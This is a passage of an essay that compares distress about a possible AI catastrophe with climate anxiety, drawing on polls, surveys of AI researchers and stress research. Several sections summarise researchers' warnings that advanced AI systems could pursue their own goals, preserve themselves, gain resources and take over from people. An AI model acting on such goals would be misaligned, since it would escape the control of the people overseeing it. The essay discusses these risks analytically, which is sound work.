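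Response style could explain both results. Some people choose high ratings whatever the question, so they would score high on both betrayal and reassurance. If they also tend to say yes, more of them would report an effect on daily life. Differences between countries probably contribute too, because India and the Philippines had the highest scores for reassurance and the highest rates of disruption. But a rough calculation from the national averages suggests these differences account for well under half of the 0.21.

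The scale for beliefs about governments is a better guide because the tendency to say yes barely affects it. Five of its nine statements favour governments and four don't, and the researchers reversed the scores for the favourable ones. Scores range from 9 to 18, with higher scores meaning a harsher view of governments. A person who said yes to everything would score 13, and a person who said no to everything would score 14. People with harsher views tended to have more negative thoughts, and the correlation was still 0.19 with worry held constant. But they also tended to report slightly *less* effect on daily life. The survey therefore modestly supports the idea that people who think governments are failing have a bleaker outlook, but it doesn't support the idea that this belief disrupts their lives.

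Hickman and colleagues go further and argue that governments' failure to limit climate change is contributing to distress and moral injury, although they did not measure moral injury. They base this partly on earlier interviews in which young people described feeling betrayed and abandoned by adults. In a press release from the University of Bath, Mitzi Tan, a 23-year-old from the Philippines, said that climate anxiety is rooted in a "deep-set feeling of betrayal because of government inaction". She also described growing up afraid of drowning in her own bedroom. Her account is good evidence of how she understands her anxiety, but she would have had reason to fear floods even if her government had been doing everything it could.

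Salla Veijonaho's research followed Finnish adolescents over time, so it comes closer to testing cause and effect. It suggests that trust in society may protect young people, but not that losing trust in a government makes them anxious. A more direct test would be to survey the same people before and after their government adopted or abandoned a major climate policy.

### Who could betray people over AI

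People depend on governments to protect them from an AI catastrophe even more clearly than from climate change. A family can move off a flood plain but not away from an AI system that threatens everyone, and only governments can force companies to be careful. Many Americans seem to agree. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control.

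People disagree about whether governments have failed to protect the public. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the reporters that this approach amounts to letting companies "do whatever they want". Yet the White House has recommended that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will probably consider this far too little, while someone who thinks the danger is tiny may see no failure.

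If inspectors ignored a crack in a dam, the residents below would have a serious complaint even while the dam held. People may have a similar complaint against governments and AI companies, even though no AI catastrophe has happened. Whether this counts as institutional betrayal depends on whether exposing people to danger is itself a harm. Smith and Freyd's examples do not settle this, because they all concern people who have already suffered.

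Companies are a harder case. If AI could kill everyone, everyone's safety depends on the companies that build it, but most people have no other relationship with them. A stranger who drives dangerously puts other people at risk without betraying them. The word "betrayal" fits better when a company has asked for trust. Anthropic, for example, has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. A customer who chose it for that reason could feel betrayed if they decided it was being reckless, while someone who never believed the claim would more likely be angry.

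AI companies also differ from the institutions that Smith and Freyd describe, which often hid or denied the danger. The heads of AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Two items in Smith and Freyd's questionnaire, on failing to take steps to prevent harm and on making it more likely, would apply to an AI company that took too many risks. The item on covering up would apply only if the company was hiding something. A warning helps people protect themselves from many dangers, but an ordinary person can do little with a warning about extinction. Such a warning may even add to the sense of betrayal, because the company cannot claim that it did not know.

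### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

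Some of his colleagues agreed with him in public. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A frightened reader could easily find this more upsetting than a warning from outside the company, because Hubinger's job is to make the technology safe.

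The size of Coxon's audience does not show that his claims were right or that his readers felt betrayed. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing helped, because public opinion had turned against data centres that year. He also points out that a claim can spread through repetition, whether it is true or false.

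People who work for AI companies are the most likely to suffer moral injury, because they may come to believe that they helped create a danger to everyone. They could also feel betrayed by their employer, since they depend on it for their income and some joined because it promised to be careful. Coxon's case does not show that he experienced either. In the posts that Fortune quotes, he expresses alarm at what the companies are doing but does not mention guilt about his own part in it.

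### Why the companies keep building

The companies' main reason for continuing is that they think stopping would not make people safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published within a week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Anthropic hopes that building AI carefully and succeeding commercially will push its competitors to be careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

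Coxon rejects this reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report on his question-and-answer session on X, he thinks a company that believes a dangerous race is inevitable should still stay out of it. In his view, Anthropic's leaders largely set off the latest race, to build self-improving AI, because they believed it would happen anyway. He also thinks they are too quick to assume that governments cannot reach an agreement.

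The disagreement is about what would happen if Anthropic stopped building AI systems. If less careful companies would build the same systems just as quickly, Anthropic may be reducing the danger, and the charge that it fails to protect people is weak. The charge is much stronger if Anthropic's work makes its competitors move faster. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether it has betrayed anyone.

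Both companies have since called for limits. Amodei's September essay proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reported that the evaluators had started work and proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

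OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

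These proposals could reassure people who believe the companies will keep their word. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive does not make the proposals insincere, but it is a good reason to want someone else to enforce them. Outside evaluators help, because people no longer have to rely entirely on a company's own account of its safety. A law would help more, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

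### What polls on trust can show

Americans are uneasy about how companies and politicians are handling AI. In the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Few thought either main party would handle it better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

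None of these figures measures betrayal. A person can want independent standards for AI companies without thinking badly of them. Disapproval of Trump's record on AI could reflect worry about jobs, or a dislike of Trump. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November directly about their trust in the leaders of major AI companies, but even this question would not separate people who had lost their trust from people who never had any.

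A survey of betrayal would have to ask whether people had ever expected a particular government or company to protect them from AI, what they thought it had done, and how they felt about that. It should name one institution at a time, so that nobody has to give a single answer about their own government and everyone else's. It should also include as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones and measure fear of AI separately, so that people who are only very frightened are not counted as feeling betrayed.

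## Expert agreement and whether the fear is taken seriously

People who are anxious about climate change can cite scientists' agreement that it is real, whereas AI researchers differ widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Therapists often take climate anxiety seriously because the threat is real, so disagreement among experts could make distress about AI look less legitimate.

### What climate scientists agree on

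In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published the best-known study of the climate consensus, based on the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change or global warming from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause. Of the rest, 97% agreed that humans are warming the planet. Critics object that this figure ignores most of the papers, but scientists rarely restate what their field regards as settled. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own full papers, the result was again 97%.

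Mark Lynas and colleagues updated the work in 2021. They took a random sample of 3,000 from more than 88,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found only four that doubted human-caused warming. They put the agreement at over 99%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called the human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. It expects further warming to bring more deadly heat, flooding and hunger, but it does not project human extinction. Some researchers, including Luke Kemp and colleagues in 2022, argue that scientists have neglected the worst possible outcomes, such as extinction. They call for studying these outcomes but do not predict that they will happen.

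Scientists agree that the climate is warming, but the belief that humanity is doomed, which many young people reported in the ten-country survey, goes well beyond that consensus.

### Whether hearing about agreement changes belief and worry

Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. According to the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in 2015, people who hear that the figure is 97% raise their estimate. They then become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, worry about it more, and support public action more.

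A replication with 6,301 Americans supported the model in 2019. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a larger experimental test with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The last column of the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| What the message changed | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of people without the message whom a typical reader would exceed |
|---|---|---|
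| Accuracy about how far scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |

People learned the fact, but the message's effect on their worry was so small that it could have been due to chance, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Some participants also read that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, which made no further difference.

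One short message can't reproduce the effect of years of news, and many participants already knew about the consensus. Even so, the results suggest that if AI researchers agreed that catastrophe was a serious danger, the average person might worry only slightly more. They are weaker evidence about people who are already frightened, since the experiment measured ordinary worry.

No one appears to have tested whether expert consensus changes how therapists, parents or the public judge a distressed person. The Oxford psychologist Patrick Kennedy-Williams treats climate anxiety differently from a phobia because the threat is real, but he is one clinician. Consensus also does not guarantee a sympathetic hearing. In the ten-country survey, almost half of the young people who had talked to others about climate change said that someone had ignored or dismissed them.

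A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether expert agreement affects how seriously people take the fear. Researchers could give therapists and parents the same description of a student who sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends, and vary only whether the student fears climate change or AI and whether experts are said to agree. If agreement matters, therapists and parents should take the student more seriously when they believe that experts agree.

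### What surveys of AI researchers found

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the most cited survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, with 2,778 participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the question most relevant to distress about AI catastrophe, which asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 participants who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

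The two averages differ because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A journalist can accurately quote the mean for a more alarming figure or the median for a calmer one.

Critics doubted that the participants were typical. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because of how the survey framed its questions. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds to the related worry that unconcerned researchers gave up halfway. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped a question, the median would still have been 5%. This is a good answer about people who started the survey, but it does not cover those who,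 like Dietterich, never did.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of its distant effects. In June and July 2024, they instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common answers.

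The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but sees fake videos every day could easily name misinformation, so the 3% does not mean that the other 97% think extinction very unlikely. The later survey shows that few researchers were thinking mainly about catastrophe in mid-2024, which is closer to a measure of worry than a probability is. However, only 7.6% of those invited responded, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

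Researchers are also more positive about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found that 119 academic experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than 1,110 members of the public when rating scenarios drawn from a list of 71. Experts' knowledge may give them a more accurate view of AI, but people who like AI are also more likely to choose it as a career.

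More recent evidence suggests greater concern, although it does not give probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what a typical employee thinks.

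### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts on the beliefs behind estimates of existential risk. The experts fell into two groups. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off if they misbehave. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and gain control, whatever its builders intended.

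In the same survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which makes them hard to place in either camp. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

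The least concerned experts also knew least about ideas from AI safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources. The survey's author suggests that sceptics might worry more if they knew these ideas. But experts' views could also affect what they learn, since researchers who think the danger is tiny have little reason to read about it, and those who find the arguments convincing may go on to work in AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, knew slightly less than others about some standard machine learning topics.

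Climate scientists can test their models against decades of temperature records, but nobody can yet observe a system far more capable than humans. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems kept designing better successors. More evidence may therefore not lead the two sides to agree soon.

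*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims "a broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. The surveys support a weaker claim. Most researchers seem to accept that the risk deserves attention, but they disagree about its size, and few name it as their main worry.

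### Warnings and reassurance from named researchers

Frightened people are more likely to hear the views of individual experts than the median answers from surveys. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with "the most important sentence", that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die as a result.

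Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, hosted the lectures. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Hinton compared humans supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

A week later, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

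Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build limits into AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, leaving people time to keep control of it.

These estimates are hard to compare. The table combines recent statements with LeCun's figure from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The figures for Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Neel Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

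| Researcher | Estimate | Of what | Within | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated | None stated |
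| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | Higher without precautions |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | None stated |

Christiano and Hubinger both mention 10%, but Christiano's figure is the risk of a takeover in a single year, while Hubinger's is the risk of extinction over ten years. If the takeover risk stayed at 10% every year, the chance of a takeover within ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is only about 1% a year. The two figures also measure different outcomes, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

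The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the date. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46% figure, alongside other people's estimates of extinction.

Headlines can lose these distinctions too. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is much stronger than Christiano's opening statement. Christiano called an AI takeover a high risk and said that many deaths were reasonably likely if it happened. Someone who saw only the subtitle would mistake a warning for a prediction, as Yglesias thinks many readers of climate news do.

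### An audience at Harvard

The Harvard survey shows how quickly a person's estimate can change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, for about 35 minutes and answered questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

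Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. Afterwards it was about 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

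Neither figure describes the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and the results include only half of them. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

The most useful finding is that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. This group also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests that a newcomer's estimate may depend heavily on which expert they hear first. Soares and Kestin did not ask how anyone felt, so the survey cannot show whether the audience left more frightened.

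### Whether fear needs a consensus

The case against treating the two fears alike starts from people's reliance on experts, since most cannot check climate models or AI safety arguments themselves. An anxious person has good grounds for believing in a danger that nearly all experts accept, but someone who believes the most frightening experts when the field is divided has made a choice that the evidence did not require. It is then reasonable for others to treat the fear as a personal opinion and for a therapist to question it.

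The usual reply is that fear does not require certainty. Suppose five engineers inspect a bridge. Three call it safe, one gives it a 5% chance of collapsing under the next car, and one gives it a 50% chance. A sensible driver would not treat their disagreement as a reason to cross. Disagreement about a danger is not evidence of safety, and a modest probability of a very large harm can justify fear.

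Suppose someone gives 90% of their trust to an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, and 10% to an expert who puts it at 50%. Their estimate should be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Although they mostly believe the sceptic, they have the same estimate as Anna and as much reason to be afraid. To reach an estimate near zero, they would have to be almost certain that the pessimist is wrong.

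The same arithmetic also lowers the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of doom. A person who gives the sceptic's view only 10% weight, and the rest to an expert who puts the chance of doom at 99%, should arrive at about 89%. Disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to worry more than LeCun does, but with less certainty than Roman Yampolskiy has.

If any warning were enough, the reply would justify fear of every predicted catastrophe. It works for AI because many researchers with relevant knowledge have given warnings, and because the median estimate of the risk in a large survey was 5%. It justifies some fear but doesn't settle how much.

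Expert consensus is a poor way to separate climate distress from distress about AI catastrophe, because whether experts agree with a person depends on exactly what that person believes.

| Belief | Support among experts |
|---|---|
| Climate change is real and will do serious harm | Nearly unanimous |
| Climate change will end humanity | Very little, and not what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects |
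| AI *might* kill or permanently disempower humanity | Substantial, with wide disagreement about the odds |
| AI will almost certainly do so | A small minority |

A teenager who is sure that climate change has doomed humanity has less expert support than one who fears that AI might doom it. But adults may be more sympathetic to the first teenager, because they know that climate change is real and may not ask what exactly the teenager expects. If so, the expert consensus that climate change is real makes some climate distress seem better founded than it is.

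### Choosing whom to believe

People who fear climate change can rely on scientists for the basic facts, while those who fear AI have to decide which scientists to trust, usually without the knowledge to judge their arguments. Reading more estimates did not settle the question for the literature graduate.

Credentials do not help much in deciding which expert to believe. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the same line of research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe at 10–20%, LeCun's at under 0.01% and Bengio's at 20%. Looking for hidden motives does not help much either, because it can discredit anyone. A company researcher may warn of danger to advertise how powerful the product is, or offer reassurance to protect its sales.

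Group loyalty can also affect people's views on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes an online debate that has become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". A person who changes their estimate of the risk may feel that they are letting down friends. This could keep some people frightened even after they hear good counterarguments, and keep others dismissive.

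A frightened person can ask what event an estimate refers to, by when, and on what assumptions. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so a reader who expects regulation has reason not to adopt it unchanged. Asking these questions won't show who is right, but it can keep a person from treating every high estimate as the same bad news.

Expert disagreement also affects how parents can respond to a child's fear. A parent who tells a worried daughter that experts think AI extinction is nonsense can quote LeCun, but she can easily find Hinton's warning and may conclude that her parent didn't check or wasn't listening. It would be more accurate to say that some leading researchers are very worried, others are not, and nobody knows the odds. This may not calm her, but she won't find out later that it was false.

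## Slow damage and sudden catastrophe

Climate change has already started, but nobody can say when an AI catastrophe would happen or whether there would be any warning. Climate anxiety research is mostly about people living with slow, partial damage, so its findings may not hold for people waiting for something sudden and total.

### How the two threats unfold

| | Climate change | The AI catastrophe that people fear |
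|---|---|---|
| Onset | Gradual, and already under way | Possibly abrupt |
| Duration | Decades to centuries | Perhaps very short, with permanent results |
| Degrees of harm | Every tenth of a degree makes it worse | Often all or nothing |
| Reversibility | Extinct species will not return, but people can stop further warming | None, by definition |
| Warning signs | Temperature records, floods, wildfires | Rapid progress in AI, which experts interpret differently |
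| Personal experience | Common | None |

*Climate-Related Distress*, a Portuguese study, describes how climate change can distress people directly, when they live through a flood or wildfire, or indirectly, when they see the damage nearby or in the news. People who fear an AI catastrophe have only the indirect kind of exposure. A family that has been through one flood knows roughly what the next will be like and how to prepare, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about extinction.

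*Anticipatory solastalgia in the Antipodes*, which covers Australia and New Zealand, argues that climate change can affect people emotionally even before they have experienced it.

The contrast between slow and sudden is also less sharp than it appears in the table. The climate has tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the system keeps changing largely by itself. For example, the Atlantic currents that carry warm water towards northern Europe could collapse, and the region might then cool sharply within decades. The Greenland ice sheet would take many centuries to melt, but it could pass its threshold much sooner. A person might therefore learn suddenly that a loss had become unavoidable, long before seeing it.

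An AI catastrophe could be gradual too. Companies, courts and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because each step saved time or money, until people could no longer take back control. People who fear this outcome can watch it develop and object along the way, much as climate campaigners do. Someone who fears a sudden takeover may have more in common with a teenager terrified of climate tipping points than with a farmer watching a drought.

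### Waiting for an electric shock

Psychologists often study anticipation by giving volunteers electric shocks. Carsten, Härpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation*, analysed 158 people, of whom 116 had a specific phobia, social anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The volunteers watched countdowns from five to one. In one condition a shock came at "1", in another it could come at any moment, and in the third there were no shocks. People were most anxious when the shock was unpredictable and least anxious when they were safe. Predictability probably helps because people also know when they can relax.

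The volunteers also completed a questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty, the tendency to find it hard to bear not knowing. A person who scored 20 points higher on its 12-to-60 scale was about 0.6 points more anxious on a seven-point scale. But this held in all three conditions, including the safe one, so it is only weak evidence that people with high scores react especially badly to unpredictable threats. The physical measures gave mixed results. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder had stronger skin responses, a sign of sweating, while waiting for unpredictable shocks, but the other patients did not differ from healthy volunteers on this measure.

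The chance of a shock matters as well as its timing. de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, asked 45 people to guess 320 times whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen. They got a painful shock to the hand whenever there was a snake, and the odds of a snake kept changing. People's stress rose and fell with their uncertainty, which is p × (1 − p) if p is the chance of a shock, and is highest when p is 50%. They were most stressed when they thought a shock was about as likely as not, and less stressed when they were fairly sure one was coming.

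The formula gives an implausible result when applied directly to AI. Ben, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70%, would have an uncertainty of 0.21, and Anna, at 5%, about 0.05. Someone at 99% would have only 0.01 and should be the calmest of the three. The shocks in the experiment were all brief and about equally bad, whereas dread of extinction also depends on how terrible the outcome would be.

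Climate change and AI catastrophe also involve different kinds of uncertainty. de Berker and colleagues distinguished the uncertainty that remains when people know the odds, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty about the odds themselves. Reported stress followed the first kind most closely. Fear of AI involves much of the second kind, because nobody knows the odds.

Participants whose stress tracked uncertainty more closely were better at predicting the shocks (a correlation of 0.37), which fits Kurth and Pihkala's account of practical anxiety. But they learned within seconds whether each guess was right, while a person who reads about AI risk every evening may go years without learning whether their fears were justified.

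These experiments give good evidence of causes, because the researchers controlled the shocks, but only over very short periods. The waits lasted seconds, whereas *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, another laboratory study, defines acute stress as lasting from minutes to a month. The shock experiments cannot show whether people who wait for years get used to a threat, become exhausted or stop thinking about it. The Hamburg volunteers had also felt at least ten practice shocks, so they knew exactly what they were waiting for.

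### Pre-traumatic stress

Research on soldiers covers longer waits. In *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan* (2015), Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin applied the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to possible future events. Their questionnaire asks about unwanted images of such events, avoidance of reminders and being constantly on edge. One item, which PsyPost quotes, is "repeated, disturbing dreams of a possible future stressful experience".

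Berntsen and Rubin gave the questionnaire to Danish soldiers before, during and after a deployment to Afghanistan. Aarhus University's *New methods in the fight against post-traumatic stress disorder* says there were 218 soldiers, but *Predictors of pretraumatic stress during the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* says 610. Soldiers with more pre-traumatic stress before they left had more PTSD symptoms during and after the deployment, even when the researchers controlled for earlier PTSD symptoms and combat exposure. PsyPost's article suggests that being on edge had primed their nervous systems to react more strongly. But the Polish paper reports that pre-traumatic stress was also associated with neuroticism and depression, so these soldiers may have been more vulnerable at every stage.

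For some soldiers, the wait may have been worse than the deployment. *Embattled Childhoods May Be the Real Trauma for Soldiers With PTSD*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Berntsen and colleagues in which about 13% of soldiers had significant symptoms before leaving that seemed to ease in the first month away. As the title suggests, their troubles may have begun long before they joined the army. Another 84% had no symptoms or recovered quickly from mild ones.

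Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of waiting. The Polish paper cites a study of 102 pregnant people, nine of whom (8.8%) had symptoms of traumatic stress about the coming birth. The pregnant people and the soldiers knew roughly when their wait would end, but people who fear an AI catastrophe do not.

The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren argues that fear of future climate harm can itself cause trauma. In *Climate Impact on Psychiatric Diagnostic Nomenclature*, published in Psychiatric News, psychiatrists describe pre-traumatic stress disorder as a possible emerging syndrome linked partly to the climate crisis. Kaplan's *Climate Trauma* examines the condition through films about terrible futures and treats it as the psychological companion of "slow violence", damage that builds up gradually.

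Critics doubt that it is a separate condition. *Coming to terms with climate change* notes that most of the discussion has been in the humanities and social sciences, and warns that it may turn ordinary distress into a medical problem. A diagnosis of PTSD normally requires exposure to a traumatic event, and seeing frightening news at home does not count.

The little direct evidence on climate change favours the critics. In *Climate Change Related Depression, Anxiety and Stress Symptoms Perceived by Medical Students*, many students said they were worried, but none scored high enough on a trauma questionnaire about climate change to suggest a clinical problem. The students had not lived through a climate disaster, so the result may not apply to people who have. People who fear an AI catastrophe have not lived through one either. Even so, a survey of medical students would probably miss a small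 group with severe symptoms.

A therapist could still use the questionnaire without accepting the diagnosis. A general question about worry would miss symptoms such as nightmares about an AI takeover.

### Climate change and COVID-19

The closest thing to a direct comparison of slow and sudden threats is a UK survey reported in *Psychological responses, mental health, and sense of agency for the dual challenges* (2022). Between August and October 2020, Lawrance, Jennings and colleagues asked 530 people aged 16 to 24 matching questions about climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. They recruited some participants through a paid online panel and others through schools and youth groups.

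| | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distress (0 to 32) | 13.08 | 11.55 |
| Typical interference with daily life (0 to 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Emotions that were stronger than for the other threat | Guilt, shame, anger, disgust, interest | Anxiety, isolation, disconnection, frustration |
| Average sense of being able to respond (−18 to 18) | 5.75 | 6.39 |

People found climate change, the slow threat, slightly more distressing than the pandemic, but the sudden threat of the pandemic disrupted their lives more. People with little or no general anxiety were more distressed by climate change than by the pandemic, but those with moderate or severe anxiety were about equally distressed by both.

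The difference in distress is less informative than it looks because it came mainly from guilt, a sense of personal responsibility and upsetting media coverage. Someone who feels no guilt about AI could be just as frightened of it and still score lower on the same questions. The researchers had also adapted the scale from climate research for the pandemic. A scale written for COVID-19 might have asked about catching the virus or infecting a grandparent. Lawrance and colleagues acknowledge that young people who cared about the climate may have been more likely to take part.

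People who felt more able to respond to climate change were more distressed about it, with an average score of 13.79 compared with 9.43 for those who felt less able. There was no such difference for COVID-19. People who care a lot about the climate may both look for things to do and feel more distressed, whereas the government told everyone what to do about the virus, whether they cared or not.

COVID-19 is an imperfect stand-in for an AI catastrophe. By August 2020 the pandemic had been under way for months, so the survey's respondents were living through a sudden crisis rather than waiting for one. People who fear AI are more like the British respondents thinking about climate change, most of whom reported little or no harm to their own lives but were distressed about the future.

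In a five-country survey that PsyPost describes, people aged 18 to 29 reacted most strongly to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, with climate change a close second and the Fukushima nuclear accident third. Anxiety was among the strongest reactions to climate change but not to the wars, whereas in the UK survey the virus, a sudden threat, caused more anxiety than climate change, a slow one. Distance may explain this better than speed. The virus could reach the British respondents and climate change could reach everyone, but the wars were not being fought in any of the five countries. If so, an AI catastrophe should cause anxiety whether people expect it to be fast or slow, because it would reach them too.

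### When forecasters expect advanced AI

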